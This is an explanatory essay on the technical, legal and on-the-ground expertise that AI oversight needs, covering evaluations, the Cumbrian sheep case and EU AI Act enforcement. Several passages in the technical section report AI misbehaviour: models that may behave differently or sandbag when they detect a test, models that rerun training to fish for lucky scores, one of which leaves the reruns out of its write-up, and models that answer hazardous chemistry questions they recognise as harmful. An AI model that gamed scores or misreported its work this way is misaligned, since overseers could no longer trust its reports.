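# The expertise needed to oversee AI systems, and how institutions combine it

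## What overseeing an AI system involves, and what counts as expertise

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that produce predictions, text, decisions or actions. They usually rely on patterns extracted from data rather than rules written by a programmer, so nobody can predict everything they will do by reading the program. Hospitals use AI systems to flag urgent scans, employers to sort job applications, and welfare offices to select claims for checking. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also build general-purpose models, which can do many tasks; the most capable are called frontier models. Oversight means finding out what an AI system does, judging whether that is acceptable, and being able to have it corrected or stopped.

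Some laws require human oversight of AI systems. The European Union's AI Act classes certain uses in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine as high-risk. Its Article 14 calls for human overseers who can understand what such a system can and cannot do and interpret its outputs correctly, as *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) explains. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. It judges oversight effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This standard is demanding, because a hospital could appoint an overseer, train her and document her work, and still not meet it.

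### Five steps, from noticing to checking

Suppose a hospital installs an alarm that reads patients' records and warns nurses when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over a year, 100 patients develop sepsis and the alarm catches 80, but on one ward it catches only 4 out of 10. Dealing with this shortfall takes five steps: noticing the problem, finding its cause, judging whether it matters, acting on it, and checking that the action worked.

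The problem on the ward is hard to notice because the overall figure of 80% looks respectable. A nurse who has seen two patients deteriorate without an alert may be the first to suspect it. An analyst could also find it by splitting the figures by ward, provided somebody recorded the missed cases as missed.

The next step is to find the cause. An engineer goes through the logs and finds that the software treats a missing blood result as a normal one, which the ward's nurses have no way to see. The nurses know the rest of the explanation, which the engineer has no reason to ask about. At night, blood samples go to the laboratory in a single batch, so results arrive hours late.

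Then somebody has to judge whether six missed patients are enough to justify a change, and what drawbacks to accept. The hospital could set the alarm to sound on weaker signs, which would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms, and staff who hear too many false alarms stop responding to them. A better test of the software would not settle how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra case caught, whether the hospital owes patients on this ward the same protection as patients elsewhere, or whether it must report the fault to anyone.

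Acting requires authority, which is divided among several people. The ward manager can have the samples sent every hour. Only the developer can change how the software handles missing results, and it may take a regulator to make the developer warn other hospitals. Finally, the hospital counts again. If the alarm now catches 8 out of 10 cases on the ward, that is encouraging, but with ten cases a year the improvement could still be luck. If false alarms have doubled, the hospital has a new problem to notice.

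These steps do not always happen in this order. A hospital might sensibly switch off the alarm before anyone knows the cause. But a failure at any step can undo good work at the others, and the steps require more than knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things an effective overseer needs: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own conduct (not being exhausted, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations create an illusion of human control when they make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

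### Who oversees

Oversight takes place at three levels: the developer that builds the model or system, the deployer and its staff, who put it into use, and public authorities. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the EU AI Act divides duties for high-risk systems. Developers, which the Act calls providers, must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, and take measures to keep the system's use within the provider's instructions.

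A single organisation can have several layers of oversight. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects an error in the report on one patient. A system designer watches for drift, a gradual change in performance, across many patients and eventually retrains the model. A compliance officer uses patients' reports to insist on retraining. These people work on different timescales and from different records. The designer, using aggregate data, may find unfairness between groups of patients that no radiologist could detect one scan at a time.

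Some public authorities only test or advise, while enforcement authorities have legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. Their weak point is information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds that regulators' oversight is currently mainly retrospective and relies on information and analysis from the firms they supervise, with a real risk that it turns into formal compliance. But an authority, unlike any other overseer, can look across firms. When many firms rely on the same technology, a change in it can harm all of them at once, in a pattern too faint for any one firm to see.

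### Three kinds of expertise, each of them mixed

Technical expertise is skill in building, testing, securing and breaking AI systems, including the scientific knowledge needed to test for dangerous capabilities. Machine-learning engineers have it, as do security testers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and biologists, who can tell whether a model's answer about a virus would help someone make a weapon or merely repeats a textbook. These specialists cannot do one another's jobs, since an excellent engineer may have no idea whether a laboratory protocol would work.

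Legal and policy expertise is the ability to turn findings into rules, decisions and remedies that are lawful, enforceable and politically accountable. Lawyers know what evidence an order needs to survive an appeal, economists can estimate what a rule will cost and how firms will respond to it, and administrators know whether an agency could carry it out.

On-the-ground expertise is the knowledge held by people who work with a system, or are subject to its decisions, where it is used. Nurses, welfare caseworkers and benefit recipients all have some. People with this expertise may also have formal qualifications, such as a nurse's professional licence, and their points of view differ. A caseworker sees hundreds of files and the software's recommendation on each, while a recipient sees the whole of one case, including what happened after the payment stopped.

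Social scientists fit awkwardly into this scheme. Oduro and Kneese (2024) argue in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* that technical assessment alone cannot govern AI, because a system's failures also depend on the institution and the people around it. They cite investigations of two crashes of autonomous vehicles under test, in which the vehicles had appropriate safety functions but the human operators rarely used them or hesitated to. Oduro and Kneese are making a case for hiring people from their own disciplines, which is a reason to read the brief with some care, but the crash example holds regardless. In the terms used here, a sociologist who studies a welfare office does not have the caseworkers' expertise, but she has a method for finding out what they know and explaining it to engineers and officials.

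### Doing a specialist's work and being able to discuss it

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) offer terms for that skill in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. They draw on their own field, where a sociologist who sets out to study physicists starts with no expertise in physics. With effort she reaches interactional expertise, which is "enough expertise to interact interestingly with participants" and to analyse what they do. Sociologists rarely reach contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the science itself. For example, a lawyer at a regulator may be able to ask a developer's engineers why they tested a model with one set of questions and not another, and to tell when the answer is evasive. She then has interactional expertise in AI testing, even though she could not have run the test herself.

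Collins and Evans argue that when two groups each have contributory expertise, their knowledge can be combined even if only one group can discuss the other's work. That group is then responsible for combining it. Because this leaves the other group exposed, Collins and Evans say that someone who can speak both groups' languages should represent it and make sure the combination is honest. They also describe managers of large scientific projects, who cannot do most of the science they coordinate but have done related science. They expect these managers to manage better because they know from experience what making a contribution involves.

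All of these are ideal types, and the boundaries between them are blurred. Collins and Evans concede that scientists have often denied that sociologists understand enough science to analyse it. The same dispute can arise in AI oversight when a developer dismisses an official's question as naive, and outsiders will find it hard to tell who is right.

They also argue that, outside their own specialism, scientists have no special authority and belong with the general public. On this view, a Nobel laureate in chemistry is not an expert on language models, and a leading AI researcher is not an expert on welfare administration.

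### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

If qualifications do not settle who is an expert, experience might. The best-known argument for this is Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), which draws on interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria, north-west England, about the aftermath of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium out of the air onto the Cumbrian fells. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and confidently assured people that the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks it extended the ban indefinitely.

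Scientists had based the forecast on observations of caesium in alkaline clay, which binds it chemically so that plants cannot take it up. The fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. It passed into the grass and then into the lambs, and the cycle repeated. The mistake took about two years to become apparent.

Meanwhile the scientists tested a remedy, bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. They spread it on plots of fellside at different concentrations, fenced sheep into the plots, and planned to compare them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers objected that these sheep were used to roaming open fell and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass. Every hill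 farmer knew that there was too little of it, and that using it up would harm the next year's lambs as well. None of this knowledge was written down. Farmers passed it from one generation to the next by word of mouth and apprenticeship.

Wynne relied heavily on the farmers' accounts, so the scientists' side is less fully represented. But the fenced sheep are good evidence, because the farmers made a specific prediction that proved correct. Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects greater than that of the government's scientists. They add that the scientists needed only to learn enough about hill farming to absorb this knowledge, without the farmers having to learn radiation science, but seemed reluctant to try.

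The case also shows the limits of such expertise. Collins and Evans credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive land, because the Sellafield nuclear site had stood nearby for decades. Wynne documents a narrower knowledge of grazing, flocks and the fells. The farmers could not have found the soil error by farming. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known of the problem and warned the government, but that an advisory system dominated by physical science had overlooked them. So the authorities lacked ecological expertise as well as the farmers' knowledge. Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, largely because of past secrecy there, while scientists insisted that it came from Chernobyl. Officials later admitted that only about half of it came from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the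 Sellafield site. The farmers were partly right, but they could not have worked out from their distrust how much of the caesium came from Sellafield.

### How far the word "expert" should stretch

If experience is enough to make sheep farmers experts, then everybody is an expert, because everybody has experience of something. An agency would have no ground for preferring one person's advice on a technical matter to another's. Collins and Evans call this the Problem of Extension. In their view, earlier scholars were right to open technical decisions to people without certificates, but failed to say where to stop.

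They reply by tying the word "expert" to specialist ability. Long practice at lying in bed does not make someone an expert, because anyone could do it at once. The farmers qualify because they had a skill that most people lack and that bore directly on the scientists' problem. People like them form small specialist groups within the public. Citizens and those with a stake in a decision also have political rights over it, which do not depend on expertise. A benefit recipient can therefore have two grounds for a hearing. The decision binds her, which entitles her to a say even if she knows nothing about the system, and she may also know something that its designers do not, such as that the request for documents arrives after the deadline for sending them. In a later summary, Collins and Evans present the theory as a guard against both relying too much on science and unlimited suspicion of experts.

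It works less well for deciding what to ask. Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, replied that Collins and Evans had misunderstood the dispute. He wrote that the public often disagrees with scientists about what the issue is, and that officials who define it as a question of risk have settled that before any expert speaks. In the hospital, the managers may ask how accurate the alarm is, while the nurses ask whether it has become an excuse to put fewer of them on the night shift. Skill in answering the managers' question can't settle whether it was the right one to ask. Similarly, AI projects that do involve front-line workers rarely give them real influence over what the tests measure, as the researcher Kenneth Holstein observed at a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025).

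### One institution or several

In the farmers' case, the necessary knowledge already existed in different places, but it was not combined. One possible remedy is to use people with enough interactional expertise to carry it between the groups that hold it. Another is to hire all three kinds of expert into one body. Both have difficulties. According to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more, and some of the understanding they need may be available only to people working close to the most advanced systems. Borrowing expertise could weaken a regulator's independence. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) notes that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, must draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates.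 The remaining question is whether one institution must hold technical, legal and on-the-ground expertise itself, or whether several can combine theirs without losing knowledge or independence.

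## What technical specialists contribute

Technical specialists do most of the work of finding out what a model does. Their main method is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. As in an exam, somebody writes questions, the model answers them, and somebody counts the correct answers. The count depends on a series of earlier decisions, and even a capable official who made them without specialists could easily end up with a precise score that means very little.

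### From a worry to a score

Before a government testing body can test whether a new model would help people cause harm with chemicals, it has to narrow the question. The discussion under *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to separate chemical from biological risk, which an outsider might treat as one thing. A pathogen can spread through a population after its release, while the harm from most chemicals depends on how much someone produces and releases. The testing body also has to decide whose misuse concerns it. A model that gives an experienced chemist no new knowledge could still help a student a lot. Evaluators call this help uplift, meaning what a person can do with the model beyond what she could do without it.

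The team then needs tasks. Exam questions are plentiful and easy to mark, but they mostly test memory. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a test of scientific misuse across 12 disciplines, criticises earlier tests for measuring factual recall instead of help in realistic situations. Questions also become less informative as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that cover dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that people can use for good or harm. They applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many tasks no longer provided useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult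 tasks that may matter for real-world risk.

An average score can hide large gains on hard questions. Suppose every recent model answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly. If an old model gets 4 of the remaining 20 right and a new one gets 12, the overall score rises only from 84% to 92%, even though the new model solves three times as many of the hard questions. Officials who use a published benchmark also can't assume that it is sound. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in one round. It verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

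Once the tasks are ready, the team tries to get the model's best work out of it, a process evaluators call elicitation. A refusal shows only how the model responds to a particular wording, though a beginner might report it as a lack of ability. Someone more persistent may find another wording that works, so specialists try many, give the model tools, and ask the developer for a version without safeguards.

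Routine settings can also distort a test's results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that set too low a limit on tokens, the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes. As a result, the tested models could not return any answer in 22% of runs. The experimenter, an AI model called GPT-6 Astra, presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A hurried human could make the same mistake. Simply giving models more room does not solve the problem, however. *VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that two models scored 60% and 59% on a test of reading scientific images, although the first used its tools 3.6 times as often per task.

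Non-specialists may not notice that scoring a model over several tries means choosing whether to require one correct answer or all of them. A model with an even chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try has an 87.5% chance of being right at least once in three tries, and a 12.5% chance of being right all three times. Artificial Analysis required all three answers to be correct, and its best model met that standard on 103 of 161 tasks. A hospital buying a system would want that figure. For misuse, one success in three may be enough if the user can tell which answer is right. Novices often can't, and a chemist is needed to judge how often they fail.

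Because specialists are expensive, evaluators increasingly use a language model to grade the answers. *SciHazard* warns that in highly technical fields these automated graders lack expertise and rely on superficial features of the wording. They could then rate a long answer full of the right vocabulary as dangerous even though it would never work.

Relying on test results assumes that the model behaves the same way elsewhere. Tests have recognisable features, such as tidy instructions, invented company names and an obvious opportunity to misbehave. A model that notices them may behave better than usual, or try less hard. An untrained tester would assume that its good behaviour was typical. Specialists can run more and less realistic versions of the same task, compare the results, and search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Even then they cannot be sure, because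 a model may react to a cue without mentioning it.

Models also sometimes work towards the score instead of the goal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips to invent a better way of training AI. When they got stuck, both repeated nearly identical training runs, so that chance would sooner or later produce a good-looking result. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye are unsure whether to call this cheating, confusion or incoherence. Either way, somebody who read only the write-ups would have come away with the wrong result.

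Finally, the team has to say what the score means. OpenAI was careful about this with MedChemBench, a set of 99 questions on medicinal chemistry that it introduced in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), OpenAI said that the results could not establish whether a model can discover new drugs or improve laboratory decisions, and that it could not rule out that the models had seen the published material before. Low scores need the same caution, because they show only what these testers got from the model with the effort they made. Hong and colleagues point out that a model meeting 65% of their requirements is not necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job, since it may have met the easier ones.

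### Why chemistry tests need chemists

A machine-learning engineer can spot a token limit set too low or a result that came from a lucky rerun, but she usually cannot judge a laboratory procedure. Textbook knowledge, such as what a compound is and which kind of reaction produces it, is already available in a library, while practical help gets someone past the point where their own attempt has failed. Telling the two apart requires knowing where such work usually goes wrong, which people learn mostly by doing it. Without a chemist, the engineer might raise the alarm over undergraduate material or overlook a dull remark that solves the hardest part.

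Models can also be strong in one of these skills and weaker in another. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's Astra earned 95.4% of the available points on MedChemBench for assembling molecular structures, but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties. OpenAI built the benchmark for drug research, not to measure danger. Still, a tester who combined these results into one "chemistry" score would have hidden the most important difference.

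The US government's model-testing centre, CAISSI, and the company Scale AI tried to measure practical help more directly with DualChem, which they released in October 2026. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on laboratory chemistry, each of which could serve either legitimate research or harm. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. Government specialists advised on the scope and on how to classify the questions. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject, and that Scale had kept the questions away from models because models learn widely distributed tests (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

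Scale tested more than 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also gave dual-use chemistry tasks to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. They scored about 32% on their own and about 48% with a model's help.

A gain of 16 points is substantial, but it is hard to say how dangerous it is. Sehwag's announcement gives neither the number of participants nor a score for specialist chemists, so it doesn't show how much of the gap to an expert the model closed. The participants could already answer a third of the questions, so they were not complete novices. Answering questions is also easier than making something. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the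 laboratory. The model may therefore help less with laboratory work than the 16-point gain suggests.

DualChem also asked the models to rate how severe each scenario was. Their ratings matched the experts' only weakly. Models often recognised that a question could be used for harm and answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that her team had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern. So a testing body could not use a model in place of chemists to judge which answers are dangerous.

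A much larger comparison of AI with specialists points the same way, though it concerns ordinary science, not hazards. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. The scientists rated whether each idea was new, feasible and likely to be true, and whether they would favour adopting it. The invitations covered 121,640 recent preprints, in fields from medicine to social science, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Automated evaluators, including the most advanced models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. Telling a model to act as a scientist, or letting it look things up, barely improved agreement.

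Some of that disagreement may be the scientists' fault, because they favoured ideas that resembled their own. Evans also found a partial remedy. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the most advanced models, and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. An automated grader can learn some of what specialists know, but only after somebody has collected thousands of their judgements.

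Testers rely much less on expert judgement in cybersecurity than in chemistry and biology, where nobody can safely try out a dangerous answer to see whether it works. In cybersecurity, a computer can check much of the work. *CyberDualEval* (2026), whose authors include security researchers from depthfirst, presents 1,290 tasks built from software vulnerabilities. For some of them, it provides working environments in which testers can run a model's answer and see whether it succeeds. Its main score still depends on a specialist's idea of how attacks proceed, because it estimates how much an answer reduces the effort that remains before misuse.

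### The jobs governments need done

Governments need these skills for more than testing. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) lists six tasks that public authorities need technical staff for. These staff help set priorities by following and explaining trends in AI, and by evaluating systems to understand their abilities and effects. They help turn policy into workable requirements by deciding which systems count as high-risk, and by writing guidelines on what developers must report, share and test. They help enforce the rules by auditing systems and advising courts on technical evidence.

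Reuel and colleagues cite the grounding of the Boeing 737 as an example of what can happen when a regulator lacks technical specialists. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, did not fully understand the risks of flight-control software implicated in two crashes. The agency classed the software as low-risk and therefore did not examine it more closely. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that industry pressure and limited resources also contributed. The example is more useful because the agency did employ engineers but lacked people who understood this particular system. Reuel and colleagues also cite US figures from 2017, well before the current AI boom, showing that fewer than 1% of people who completed a doctorate in AI went into government, while more than 65% joined private companies. They are themselves technical researchers arguing that governments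 need more technical researchers, although they accept that choices about values lie beyond technical expertise.

Two years later, the evaluation task is still far from complete, and foreign policy is an example. Officials are exploring language models for analysis, planning and decision support in diplomacy and defence. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, searched for public research that tests AI on this work. They screened 79,954 records published between 2018 and April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 relevant papers. Only five examined real statecraft, and the other seven used substitutes such as the board game Diplomacy. Another 413 papers covered related subjects, including cyber operations and general negotiation.

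Hiring more machine-learning engineers would not be enough to close this gap. Pozniak and Sania note that benchmark builders rarely have practitioners check a model's output, and that diplomats disagree about what counts as success. They want testers to break the work into smaller tasks. Testers can check whether a model cited its evidence faithfully or flagged an ambiguous clause, even if nobody can score "good diplomacy". Governments also have limited means of examining the systems they buy, and secrecy makes it hard to tell how many of them rely on the same few models and could fail together. The search covered only public research, so governments may have better tests that they keep classified.

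Following trends is also getting harder. In November 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, published its latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It reports that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Even if a government fills its technical posts, its specialists may find that their methods go out of date faster than they can replace them.

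### Whether AI can replace scarce specialists

Governments that struggle to find specialists might reasonably ask whether AI models, which are improving quickly, could do the work instead. Models can already do some of it. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test of Epoch AI's work because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Pozniak and Sania narrowed down their records by matching search terms, had language models help judge the 1,370 most promising ones, and labelled the most relevant papers by hand.

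Models can also check research. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories let 936 AI agents write studies and review one another's for twelve weeks. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 posted corrections to their own claims before publishing them. Maier considers the agents reliable checkers when they run the code. This condition is important because many of the judgements in a chemical-risk evaluation cannot be checked by running code, whereas the organisers had chosen research in which every result could be.

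Models are now strong at designing studies, too. In *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, 杨 (2026) reports a blind comparison in political economy between AI models and Jim Snyder, a leading scholar. GPT-6.2 Astra's research designs beat Snyder's 93% of the time, but no OpenAI model won even half of the comparisons at choosing a question worth studying. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did clearly better than Snyder at choosing questions. One scholar in one field is a narrow baseline, but weakness at choosing questions would matter in an evaluation, which starts with choosing which risk to examine.

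Epoch AI has the most direct evidence on how well AI models do whole jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with roughly the information a new employee would get and one attempt at each. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did well at coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Hong and colleagues report that Fable 5.1, even with many examples of Epoch's graphics, produced a chart too crowded to get its message across, while a human designer drew a simple one. Hong (2026) adds in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six models in November, including these two newer ones, and that none met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. An agency that chose an AI assistant by its benchmark scores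 could easily expect too much of it.

These tests may understate what models can contribute, since an agency would let its staff correct a draft and send it back. The results also go out of date quickly. But in the experiment that Owen and Bye describe, the models' shortcomings went beyond polish. The best attempt achieved only 15% of the improvement from a human-designed method, and researchers had to check every claim the models made about their own work. Such checking takes experience. Someone who had never run an evaluation could easily have accepted GPT-6 Astra's account of the 22% of runs that produced no answer.

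For now, AI tools can save a testing body many hours of coding, sorting and chart-making, and probably let one specialist supervise more work than before, but they do not replace specialists. Using these tools for oversight also raises a problem that ordinary research does not, because the AI tool may come from the same developer as the model being tested. A model might also favour its own answers, or those of a closely related model, over better ones. A testing body would need specialists to check for that bias before letting a model grade such answers.

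## What legal and policy specialists contribute

Legal specialists have to prepare for a developer's objections to a test, preferably before the test begins, because even a sound result does not oblige anyone to act. Suppose the AI Office tests a new model and finds that it gives people with little training substantial help with dangerous chemistry. The developer can still object that the Office had no right to run the test, that the law does not cover the model, or that the company had no chance to answer the evidence.

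### From a finding to a binding measure

An authority needs a legal basis, meaning a provision that gives it the power it wants to use. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying, if the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a model "with systemic risk", the Act's most closely supervised class. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing. Without such a power, testers depend on the developer's goodwill, and the developer may stop cooperating when the results become inconvenient. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice more fully than a binding law and still carry no penalty for ignoring it.

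A regulator must also have jurisdiction over the company. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the AI Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and that developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that companies may be covered even if they keep a model in-house. Within the EU, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities generally enforce those on high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that the Commission's AI Office takes over when one company builds both the model and the system that runs on it. If the wrong authority issued an order, the company would have an easy ground for challenging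 it.

The law has to define what it covers, including whether an updated model is still the same model. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle. Without this rule, a company could respond to a finding about one version by releasing a slightly different one.

The evidence an authority needs depends on what it wants to do. The Commission can order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding (one that holds at first sight) that the developer has broken the rules, if there is a risk of serious damage. Under Article 93, it needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk to request safeguards after an evaluation. To impose a fine, it must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. DualChem's 16-point gain, from an unstated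 number of participants, might justify asking the developer for more information, but few lawyers would want to defend a fine with it. A dangerous ability is not an offence in itself, because the Act requires developers to assess and reduce such risks. Lawyers therefore have to show what the company failed to do, in addition to what the engineers found about the model.

The company must be able to respond to the findings against it. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives it at least 21 days to respond in writing to preliminary findings, and access to the documents behind them. Where those documents contain other companies' secrets, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full versions. The company may also object to an outside evaluator who lacks independence. These steps take time, but they matter because a court can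 annul a decision that the company had no fair chance to contest. Responding also lets the company point out mistakes, since a developer might be the first to notice that a bad setting, such as a token limit set too low, had spoiled the test. The regulation also protects the Commission, which can make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers did.

If the finding stands, the authority needs a remedy. Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a developer add safeguards, restrict a model, or withdraw it. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that ignores such a request up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. People harmed by a system depend largely on the authorities to enforce the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act gives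 them no right to sue under it, although they can complain to a national authority or sue under other laws.

Finally, the company can appeal. According to Recital 169 in the Act's preamble, the EU's Court of Justice may review any decision the Commission takes under the Act, and may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Appeals allow the Court to correct an authority's errors and clarify vague terms. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), so the Court has had little time to interpret them. The Commission's note on its enforcement powers describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. By October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter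 #112* (Uuk, 2026) was reporting criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

### How to calculate the 10^25 threshold

Many of these powers depend on whether a model is classified as having systemic risk. Article 51 classifies a model this way if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test for that before the model exists, and the comparison changes with every major release. The Act therefore presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

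The Commission's guidelines give the usual estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations, which makes six. Take two models trained on 15 trillion tokens, one with 400 billion parameters and the other with 70 billion:

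6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

The larger model is well above the threshold, and the smaller one reaches 63% of it. With this much text, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, so entering the total would give too high a figure.

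A developer can also estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed, would reach 10^25 operations in a little over 23 days. An engineer at the AI Office who had both estimates could check one against the other.

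Deciding what to count takes legal judgement as well as arithmetic. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples and trains on the best 10, the computation used to write all 100 counts, unless the examples are publicly accessible. Failed experiments and safety tests do not count. The Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a model with a reported 8 × 10^24 operations could have taken 1.04 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold.

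### Why the Act does not rely on the threshold alone

Lawyers want a fixed computing threshold because people can apply it without first agreeing on what "advanced" means. Developers plan their computing well before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will. Two companies that use the same amount of computing get the same treatment, and a company that fails to notify can't easily claim it misunderstood the rule.

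Engineers object that the number of operations measures how much computing went into training a model, not what the model can do. Better data or a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, but the computing used to train the larger model does not count towards the small one's total. Trained on the outputs of a good enough model, the 70-billion-parameter model could outperform the 400-billion one and stay below the threshold. The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability.

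The Act deals with this by letting both sides depart from the number. The developer of the 400-billion model must notify the Commission, but may argue that its model falls well short of the most advanced ones, for example by citing benchmark results. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot win the argument by citing its safeguards, because the Commission still counts a risk that needs safeguards as a risk.

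The Commission can designate the 70-billion model even without the presumption, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and compute. Six months after designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

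This is a sensible compromise, though it needs continuous technical work. Officials will spend their time on notices about unremarkable models if the threshold is too low, and will have to find the dangerous ones themselves if it is too high. The Commission must change the threshold when the technology requires it, but the official text still gave 10^25 in July 2026.

### Whether technologists should lead

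Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, thought that technologists already had too much influence on AI policy in the United States. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023), he counted only four people without technical backgrounds among the 26 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the White House. He argued that people who understand how a model works have no special knowledge of its effects on wages, copyright or schools, so policies that only technologists write will have blind spots. Collins and Evans made much the same point about scientists outside their specialism.

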